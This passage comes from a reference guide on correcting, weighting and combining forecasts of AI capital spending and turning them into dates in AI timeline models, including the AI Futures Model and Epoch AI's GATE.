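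Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a different scenario but in line with forthcoming AI Futures Project work, projects a much sharper slowdown. World AI compute historically grew 3.4× a year and now grows about 2.2×, and the forecast is for growth to fall to 1.25× by 2031. The projected total that year is about 370 GW, whereas the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast was 435 GW by 2030. The main limit is the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 should exist by 2031, and half their capacity could produce enough AI chips for 390–430 GW.

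The effect of the 1.25× growth rate depends on whether it measures power or operations. The forecast's totals are in gigawatts, and each gigawatt supports about a third more computation every year, so 1.25× in power would be about 1.7× in operations. At that rate, a threshold five years away on the old trend would take 7.3 years to reach if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and 12 years if it depends on compute fully. If the 1.25× already measures operations, the threshold would take 9 and 29 years, respectively. These figures assume that the leading lab grows no faster than the world and that the slow rate applies from the start, so they apply to thresholds that are still five years away in 2031.

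A shortage of lithography machines would limit chip production however much investors wanted to spend. Analysts' forecasts of flat capex from 2028 to 2030 could then prove correct, but because of a chip shortage rather than for the reasons analysts give. But shortages also raise prices, so spending might keep rising after growth in compute had slowed.

### The AI Futures Model

Users of the group's newer model specify how the leading lab's compute and human workforce change over time. The lab divides the compute between training, experiments and running AI workers. Experiments and coding labour together produce better software, so more spending brings the date forward through both experiments and larger training runs, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

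*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down why the date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a lab's best programmers at far greater speed, moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The comparison uses one modeler's central settings:

| Revision | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up of research by early AI systems | 2 years |
| New estimates for other parameters, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
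| Slower growth in the leading lab's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

More than half of the two-year change comes from errors in the old model. It left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug made AI systems speed up research too much in the years before the milestone. The modelers attribute the shift more to better modelling than to new evidence. Only one of the five years relates to input forecasts, which include the workforce as well as compute.

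The modelers lowered their compute path in December 2025, shortly before companies announced spending plans far above the consensus. In August 2026 they updated much of the model but not the inputs. One of them noted that the compute path still dated from December and that his expectations for AI capex had risen since.

Suppose the outdated inputs were too low by as much as Wall Street's forecast was. In December the consensus for 2026 spending was $527 billion, compared with about $730 billion now, a log difference of 0.33. Correcting a one-off error of that size would bring the forecast date forward by less than two months if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and by about three months if it depends on compute fully. The true effect would be smaller, because higher component prices account for some of the extra spending. An error in the growth rate would matter more. If the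 model had the leading lab's compute growing 3.0× a year when the true rate was 3.6×, a threshold that was really five years away would appear five to ten months too late.

Other disputed inputs matter more than the spending assumptions. In August the modelers added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially until AI can replace all of a lab's programmers. One modeler set uplift at 2× now and 20× at that point, so uplift minus one has to grow 19-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. This takes 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling, or 15 months at the 3.5 months suggested by surveys of Anthropic's staff. If uplift is only 1.04× today, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, it takes almost four years at five months per doubling.

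The simple version of this method needs no spending forecast, but it assumes that whatever has been driving the uplift, including rising compute, will continue. Spending could matter more after coding is automated, in the runs where progress stalls for lack of compute. A small error in the compute projected for 2028 could grow large by then.

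## How to discount and combine spending projections

A modeler who needs a spending figure for 2030 can choose between a consensus that has been too low every year since 2023 and a trend that can't last much longer. Neither has a track record of predicting spending four years ahead. The procedure below corrects each projection for its issuer's past errors, weights the results by their reliability, and adds a probability that spending falls. The procedure is this reference's own synthesis. The weighting formula is standard statistics, but the order of the steps and the numbers in the example are judgements that nobody has tested on AI spending.

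### Correcting for past errors

Before correcting anything, the modeler should check that the projections cover the same spending. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that the usual figure, the consensus for American hyperscalers, omits private companies and firms elsewhere, and includes some capex unrelated to AI. Once the definitions match, the correction is

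> corrected forecast = forecast × e^(s × m)

Here m is the issuer's average log error at the same horizon, and s is the share of the correction that the modeler trusts, from 0 to 1.

The consensus forecast for the four largest companies' spending in 2027 is $1.04 trillion. Consensus forecasts at the start of the past three years had log errors of +0.30, +0.32 and +0.27, so the mean error, m, is about 0.30. Applying the full correction raises the 2027 forecast to $1.40 trillion, which is 92% more than in 2026. Spending has not grown that fast in any year of the boom, so the full correction is probably too large. Setting s, the share of the correction applied, to one half gives $1.21 trillion, or 66% growth. Three errors from a single boom are too little evidence for a much larger correction.

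Older long-range projections need updating for what has happened since. In November 2025 UBS expected global AI capex of $423 billion that year, $571 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. It forecast 35% growth in 2026, but the four largest companies are on course for 75%, a log error of 0.26, or a factor of about 1.3. Raising the 2030 figure by the same factor, which keeps UBS's growth rates after 2026, gives about $1.7 trillion.

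Citigroup's forecast also looks out of date. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that in September 2025 the bank expected hyperscalers to spend $490 billion on AI in 2026 and more than $2.8 trillion through 2029. The current consensus is that the four largest companies' total capex will pass $2.8 trillion by the end of 2028. Some of that isn't AI spending, but anyone who uses Citigroup's total today is probably using a figure that is too low.

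No issuer has a usable record for forecasts four years ahead. The nearest evidence is the three-year error from applying the consensus growth rate of 20% from 2023 onwards, which was +1.0. Correcting the 2030 consensus by that much would raise it from $1.2 trillion to $3.3 trillion based on one observation. It is better to leave the 2030 consensus uncorrected and average it with the trend. Averaging already allows for the consensus having missed the boom, so correcting it as well would count the same evidence twice.

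### Weighting forecasts that share their errors

Suppose two forecasts have error variances σ₁² and σ₂² on the log scale, and their errors have correlation ρ. The weight on the first forecast that minimises the variance of the combined error is

> w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the other forecast gets the rest. The modeler applies the weights to the logarithms of the forecasts, so equal weights give the geometric mean. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance, and a forecast with half the variance gets twice the weight.

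Correlation limits how much a modeler gains from collecting more forecasts. If N equally reliable forecasts all have the same correlation with each other, they are worth only

> N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five bank projections with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Banks' long-range totals do seem to move together. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its total for four companies through 2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion, according to Business Today (2026). JPMorgan raised its global total from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in the same month, according to Fortune (2026). Both banks had seen the same company guidance, so their agreement adds little.

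The record since 2023 narrowly supports giving the consensus and the trend equal weight. The trend method, which repeats the previous year's growth rate, had errors of +0.51, +0.02 and +0.06 for 2024 to 2026. The consensus errors varied much less from year to year, but both methods had a root-mean-square error of 0.30.

The data can't support more precise estimates of the weights. Suppose a modeler adds the brokers' telecoms forecasts for 2001, when the brokers' error was about −0.46 and repeating the previous year's growth would have given an error of about −0.58. If the modeler ignores the correlation between the two sets of errors, the consensus now gets 56% of the weight, and the combined forecast for 2030 is $2.6 trillion. Including the correlation, which is about 0.83, raises the consensus's weight to 82% and cuts the forecast to $1.6 trillion. Those four pairs of errors also come from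 one-year forecasts, so they are weak evidence of performance over four years.

Correcting a forecast and then measuring its variance on the same data also makes the forecast look more reliable than it is. After a correction of 0.30, the three consensus errors since 2023 are all within 0.03 of zero, so the formula would give the consensus more than 99% of the weight. The errors are that small because the correction was fitted to those same years. With so few observations, equal weights are safer.

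### The 2030 example

The example starts from Vanguard's series, in which capex rises from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, or about 1.7× a year. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring capex to $6.7 trillion in 2030, while the consensus projection is $1.2 trillion.

The trend figure of $6.7 trillion for 2030 needs checking against the size of the economy. Figures in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) imply world output of about $104 trillion in 2025. If output grows 5% a year in nominal terms, $6.7 trillion would be about 5% of it in 2030. That would also exceed the roughly $5.7 trillion that *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) projects for all US private fixed investment in 2027. Wachter and Wachter calculate that five hyperscalers' capex will be 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, well above the telecoms boom's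 peak of about 1.5%.

Financing limits spending sooner. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research, a London technology share analysis firm, expects a $600 billion financing gap as cloud companies build more data centres. Spending of $6.7 trillion is therefore possible only if AI is already earning enormous sums by around 2029, or if investors are certain that it soon will.

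Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar check. It extrapolated the cost of the largest training cluster and found that the power needed in 2030 was unreasonably high, so Epoch AI lowered its investment paths. It ended with a median of $200 billion for the largest cluster in 2030 and plausible extremes of $30 billion and $1 trillion, then compared the paths with forecasts from 13 of its staff. The plausible extremes still differ by a factor of more than 30, which is reasonable given how little was known.

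The geometric mean of $1.2 trillion and $6.7 trillion is about $2.8 trillion. Spending would have to grow 38% a year from 2026 to reach that level, which would be about 2% of world output. This is a reasonable central figure if the boom continues, but it doesn't account for the chance that spending falls.

Suppose the chance of a sharp reversal is 15% a year, an illustrative figure at the top of the range that past booms suggest. Some evidence supports a high figure. 金融界 reports that the investment bank Jefferies saw credit spreads widen markedly in the autumn of 2026 and investors become less willing to finance AI projects. At 15% a year, the probability that boom conditions last all four years is 0.85⁴, or 52%. A modeler who uses only the $2.8 trillion figure therefore ignores a 48% chance of a sharp reversal.

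For the other half, suppose spending falls 30% in the year of the reversal and then stays flat. Spending in 2030 ranges from $0.5 trillion, if the fall comes in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, if it comes in 2030. The average over all outcomes is $1.9 trillion, but a timeline model shouldn't use that number alone, because most of the probability lies well above or well below it and the delay from a slump isn't proportional to the lost spending.

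If analysts have already lowered the consensus to allow for a slump, this step would count that risk twice. They probably haven't, since the flat forecasts after 2027 seem to reflect a lack of information. But a modeler who believes they have should use a smaller reversal probability.

Wachter and Wachter's model provides a rough cross-check. In it, annual AI investment after 2030 settles at $441 billion, $1,186 billion or $3,192 billion, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, a range similar to the one above. However, these probabilities come from assuming a 50% chance of a further productivity boom in each of two years, and they chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty. They also calibrated the model partly on forecast capex for 2026 and 2027, so it isn't independent of the consensus.

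### From spending to dates

The table applies the delay formulas to an ability that is five years away if training compute keeps growing 3.6× a year and algorithms keep improving 3.0× a year. In the table, compute growth slows by as much as spending growth, except in the lasting slump, where compute grows only 1.4× a year, all from cheaper hardware. The figures leave out the lag between paying for chips and using them.

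| Spending path | Spending in 2030 | Wait if algorithms don't depend on compute (years) | Wait if they depend on it fully (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | $6.7 trillion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | $2.8 trillion | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Consensus | $1.2 trillion | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 30% fall in 2028, then 38% growth again | $1.4 trillion | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 30% fall in 2028, then flat indefinitely | $0.8 trillion | 8.0 | 17.9 |

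The fourth path and the consensus reach similar spending in 2030, but the ability arrives sooner on the fourth path because growth has resumed. A single spending figure for 2030 therefore isn't enough to date anything that arrives later.

With a 15% yearly chance of reversal, the average wait depends on whether reversals last. If every reversal is a one-year dip, the average is 5.6 years when algorithms don't depend on compute and 6.3 when they do. If every reversal turns into a lasting slump, the averages are 6.6 and 11.4 years. The median moves much less because the boom continues in slightly more than half of the cases, so reversal risk mostly lengthens the tail of late dates.

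Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute affects the result most, especially when a slump lasts. Assuming that it does adds ten years in the last row of the table, while choosing the consensus over the trend adds only 1.1 to 2.5 years. With lasting slumps, cutting the yearly chance of a reversal from 15% to 5% shortens the average wait from 6.6 to 5.9 years or from 11.4 to 8.0. Modelers should therefore spend most of their time on how algorithms improve and what happens after a crash, and very little on choosing between banks' projections.

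### Counting investors' optimism twice

So far the procedure has treated spending as a cause of AI progress, but it is also a consequence. Investors spend because they expect AI to improve, so a spending projection already assumes some AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reasons that continued investment allows compute to grow, more compute predicts better AI, and the prospect of better AI makes continued investment likely. The opposite scenario is also coherent, in which AI disappoints, investment falls and progress slows further.

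A modeler can reasonably use a spending projection as an input, because the money buys chips that researchers can use to train models, even if the buyer had poor reasons for the purchase or investors later regret it. It would be a mistake to also treat the projection's size as a sign that AI is advancing quickly, as if the companies' confidence were separate evidence.

Suppose a modeler thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a very high spending projection is twice as likely to appear if progress will be fast. One such projection raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 67%. Three projections, treated as independent, raise it to 89%. If all three follow the same company guidance, the probability should still be 67%. If the company's executives are confident only because of benchmark scores and revenue figures that the modeler has already taken into account,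 it should stay at 50%, because the projections add no new evidence.

Executives see unreleased models and customers' orders that outsiders don't, so their spending deserves some weight as evidence. It is hard to say how much, because they also spend in response to rivals and shareholders.

Wachter and Wachter make the inference from spending to belief explicit. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, then ask how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify the observed investment. The five largest spenders had about $620 billion of AI capital before the boom, by their estimate, and will invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. With a quarter of the capital wearing out each year, the implied increase in productivity is

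> (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

so managers are behaving as if AI capital had become 2.7 times as productive.

Wachter and Wachter caution that this is what managers believe, and managers may be wrong. The investment could be a bubble, as in the fibre build-out of the 1990s. Companies in a race where the winner takes most of the market may also invest more in total than the market can repay, because each plans to be the winner. Caution or a wish to protect monopoly profits could instead bias the estimate downward. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when they wrote. A modeler who put the 2.7 into a timeline model as evidence of AI's abilities and the same capex as a source of compute would use one set of forecasts twice.

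Double counting also makes a timeline model's range of dates too narrow. Suppose the modeler's estimates of spending and of the compute the ability requires each have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is 1.13. But spending will tend to be higher when AI turns out to need less compute, because good results attract money. A correlation of -0.5 between the two raises the combined figure to 1.39, which makes both early and late dates more likely.

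Timeline models should make later spending depend on what AI achieves earlier in the same simulation. For example, الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs strategists that five American hyperscalers will spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. They calculate that the companies would need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue in the following years to break even. A modeler can ask whether the AI systems the model predicts for 2028 could plausibly earn that much. If they couldn't, spending in that run should slow or fall. If they could earn several times as much, spending should stay near the trend.

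The problem grows the further ahead a projection looks. It is small for the next year or so, because companies have already ordered most of what they will buy, but spending in 2032 depends almost entirely on what AI can do by then.

### Deriving investment inside the model

The most thorough remedy is to calculate how much investors would spend instead of using published projections. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) does this for the whole world economy. Golub, an economist who reviewed it, praised its detailed treatment of how hardware and software efficiency improve.

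GATE has three linked parts. One converts investment into effective compute, another converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and the last converts automation into economic output, some of which goes back into AI. The stock of effective compute C changes according to

> dC/dt = g × C + I × H × S − δ × C

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency, I is spending on new hardware, H is the computing power a dollar buys, S is software efficiency and δ is the rate at which hardware wears out. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware improves only new purchases. Research spending raises both H and S, with returns that can diminish as easy improvements run out. Rapid expansion also costs extra, because suppliers can't scale up smoothly.

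An imaginary planner then chooses how much the world consumes, invests in AI and invests in everything else, to maximise the value of consumption over time. The model therefore calculates spending without using analysts' forecasts, and the planner invests more if AI becomes more useful.

GATE's default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. UBS estimates that actual AI capex that year was $423 billion. If read as a forecast, GATE's figure was too high by a factor of about 59, a log error of −4.1.

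Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, explain where the number comes from. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. Automating even slightly sooner is therefore worth trillions, so the planner invests heavily at once. They argue that actual investment may well be too low, but say GATE is better for broad qualitative lessons than for precise predictions.

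Two of the model's optional features should reduce investment, but they still leave it far above actual spending. One makes the planner ignore most of the wider benefits of research, as a private company might, and by itself hardly changes investment in 2025. The other makes the planner think automation is equally likely to continue or stop after AI can do 30% of tasks. Using both cuts investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around 37 times what companies spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest further reasons for the gap, including future regulation, the cost of robots and conformism, but they can't identify the main one.

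Part of the answer is probably that real investors can't act like the planner. Companies compete, borrow at interest and capture only some of the value they create, whereas GATE has no markets or interest rates. Epoch AI's essay on lead times called the $25 trillion figure dubious because real investors expand in steps. GATE also assumes, as Epoch AI acknowledged when launching it, that AI can eventually do any task given enough compute, which investors may doubt.

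GATE's spending result also affects its other forecasts. In the default run, world output grows 23% in 2027, which empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out as the model's most startling claim. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. Deriving investment avoids double counting only by replacing investors' beliefs with the modeler's assumptions about automation. Spending predictions based on those assumptions have so far been much worse than any analyst's.

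A compromise is to start from actual spending and let the model determine only how it changes. Spending begins at about $0.8 trillion in 2026, follows guidance and orders for a year or two, and then responds to the AI revenue in each simulated run, within limits on financing and construction. This keeps GATE's most useful idea, that investment responds to results, but drops its starting level. The strength of the response would still be a guess, since there has been only one AI boom to estimate it from.

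### Two objections to the procedure

One objection is that correcting for recent underestimates fits the procedure to a single boom. The correction has worked so far. Adding the 2024 error to the 2025 consensus would have given a growth forecast of about 62%, and actual growth was 66%. Adding the average of those two years' errors to the 2026 consensus would have given 83%, and 75% now looks likely. But in late 2000, the same correction would have raised the telecoms brokers' forecast from 20% to 62% and worsened their log error from about −0.46 to −0.76.

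The possibility of a repeat of 2001 is a reason to shrink the correction, and it is possible to estimate by how much. Suppose the uncorrected error will be +0.30 if the boom continues, with probability 85%, and −0.46 if it ends, with probability 15%. The correction that minimises the expected squared error is

> 0.85 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.46 ≈ 0.19

or a little under two-thirds of the full 0.30. That is for a modeler who wants a single number. One who simulates the boom and the reversal separately can apply a larger correction in the runs where the boom continues and none in the others.

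The other objection is that people choose reference classes such as telecoms after they know how they turned out. This is true, and the choice affects the estimated risk of a slump. Wachter and Wachter compare AI with the British Industrial Revolution, American railways, East Asia's growth miracles and the IT boom of 1995–2005. Those are episodes of lasting growth, so an estimate based on that list alone would probably be too low. Telecoms makes the risk look too high because that boom ended in a slump.

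A better reference class would include every industry that meets a rule fixed in advance, such as investment tripling within three years. Nobody appears to have assembled one with matching forecasts. Until someone does, the practical approach is to run the model with several reversal probabilities and check whether the conclusion changes. The chance that the boom lasts four years is 81% if the yearly risk of reversal is 5%, 52% if it is 15%, and 32% if it is 25%. Leaving reversals out of the model sets the risk to zero, which no reference class supports.

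### Advice by horizon and by type of projection

For the next 18 months, modelers should rely on company guidance and the consensus, and raise both modestly. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, and the half-corrected consensus is $1.21 trillion. The difference moves a forecast date by only one or two months. Modelers can check these projections against signed contracts. Microsoft's leases that had yet to begin rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and Alphabet has $152 billion of leases and other obligations still to start. Over this period, adjusting for component prices is more important than improving the dollar forecast.

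For spending two to four years ahead, modelers should take the geometric mean of the consensus forecast and the extrapolated trend, include some probability that spending falls, and check the result against the data centres and chip factories that companies are building. They should model the fall both as a temporary dip and as a lasting slump. Published projections are still somewhat useful over this period, mostly for estimating what companies could afford if growth slowed.

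Published dollar projections for five or more years ahead deserve almost no weight. For those years, a timeline model should calculate spending from its own estimate of AI earnings, within a limit set by the size of the economy. If spending reached $2.8 trillion in 2030 and kept growing 38% a year while world output grew 5%, it would pass a tenth of world output around 2036. So spending growth has to slow within a decade unless AI has made the whole economy grow much faster.

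For particular types of projection, the following adjustments seem reasonable. The percentages assume that the boom continues.

| Projection | What to use it for | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | The current year and the next | Raise by 10–20% early in the year and by little or nothing late in it |
| Consensus for next year | The starting point for a near-term forecast | Raise by 15–20% |
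| Consensus three or more years ahead | A low-growth path | Average with the trend; don't treat the plateau as a prediction |
| Market-research forecasts | Growth rates within a defined market | Match definitions; add a chance of a downturn |
| Bank and consultancy totals | Scenarios | Convert to a yearly path; count several as little more than one |
| Suppliers' long-range projections | An optimistic scenario | Give more weight to orders and factory plans |
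| AI labs' plans | One lab's compute over the next 12–18 months | Treat later years as conditional on funding |
| Trend extrapolation | A high-growth path | Check against financing, power and world output |
| Investment derived inside a model | How spending responds to AI progress | Start from actual spending |
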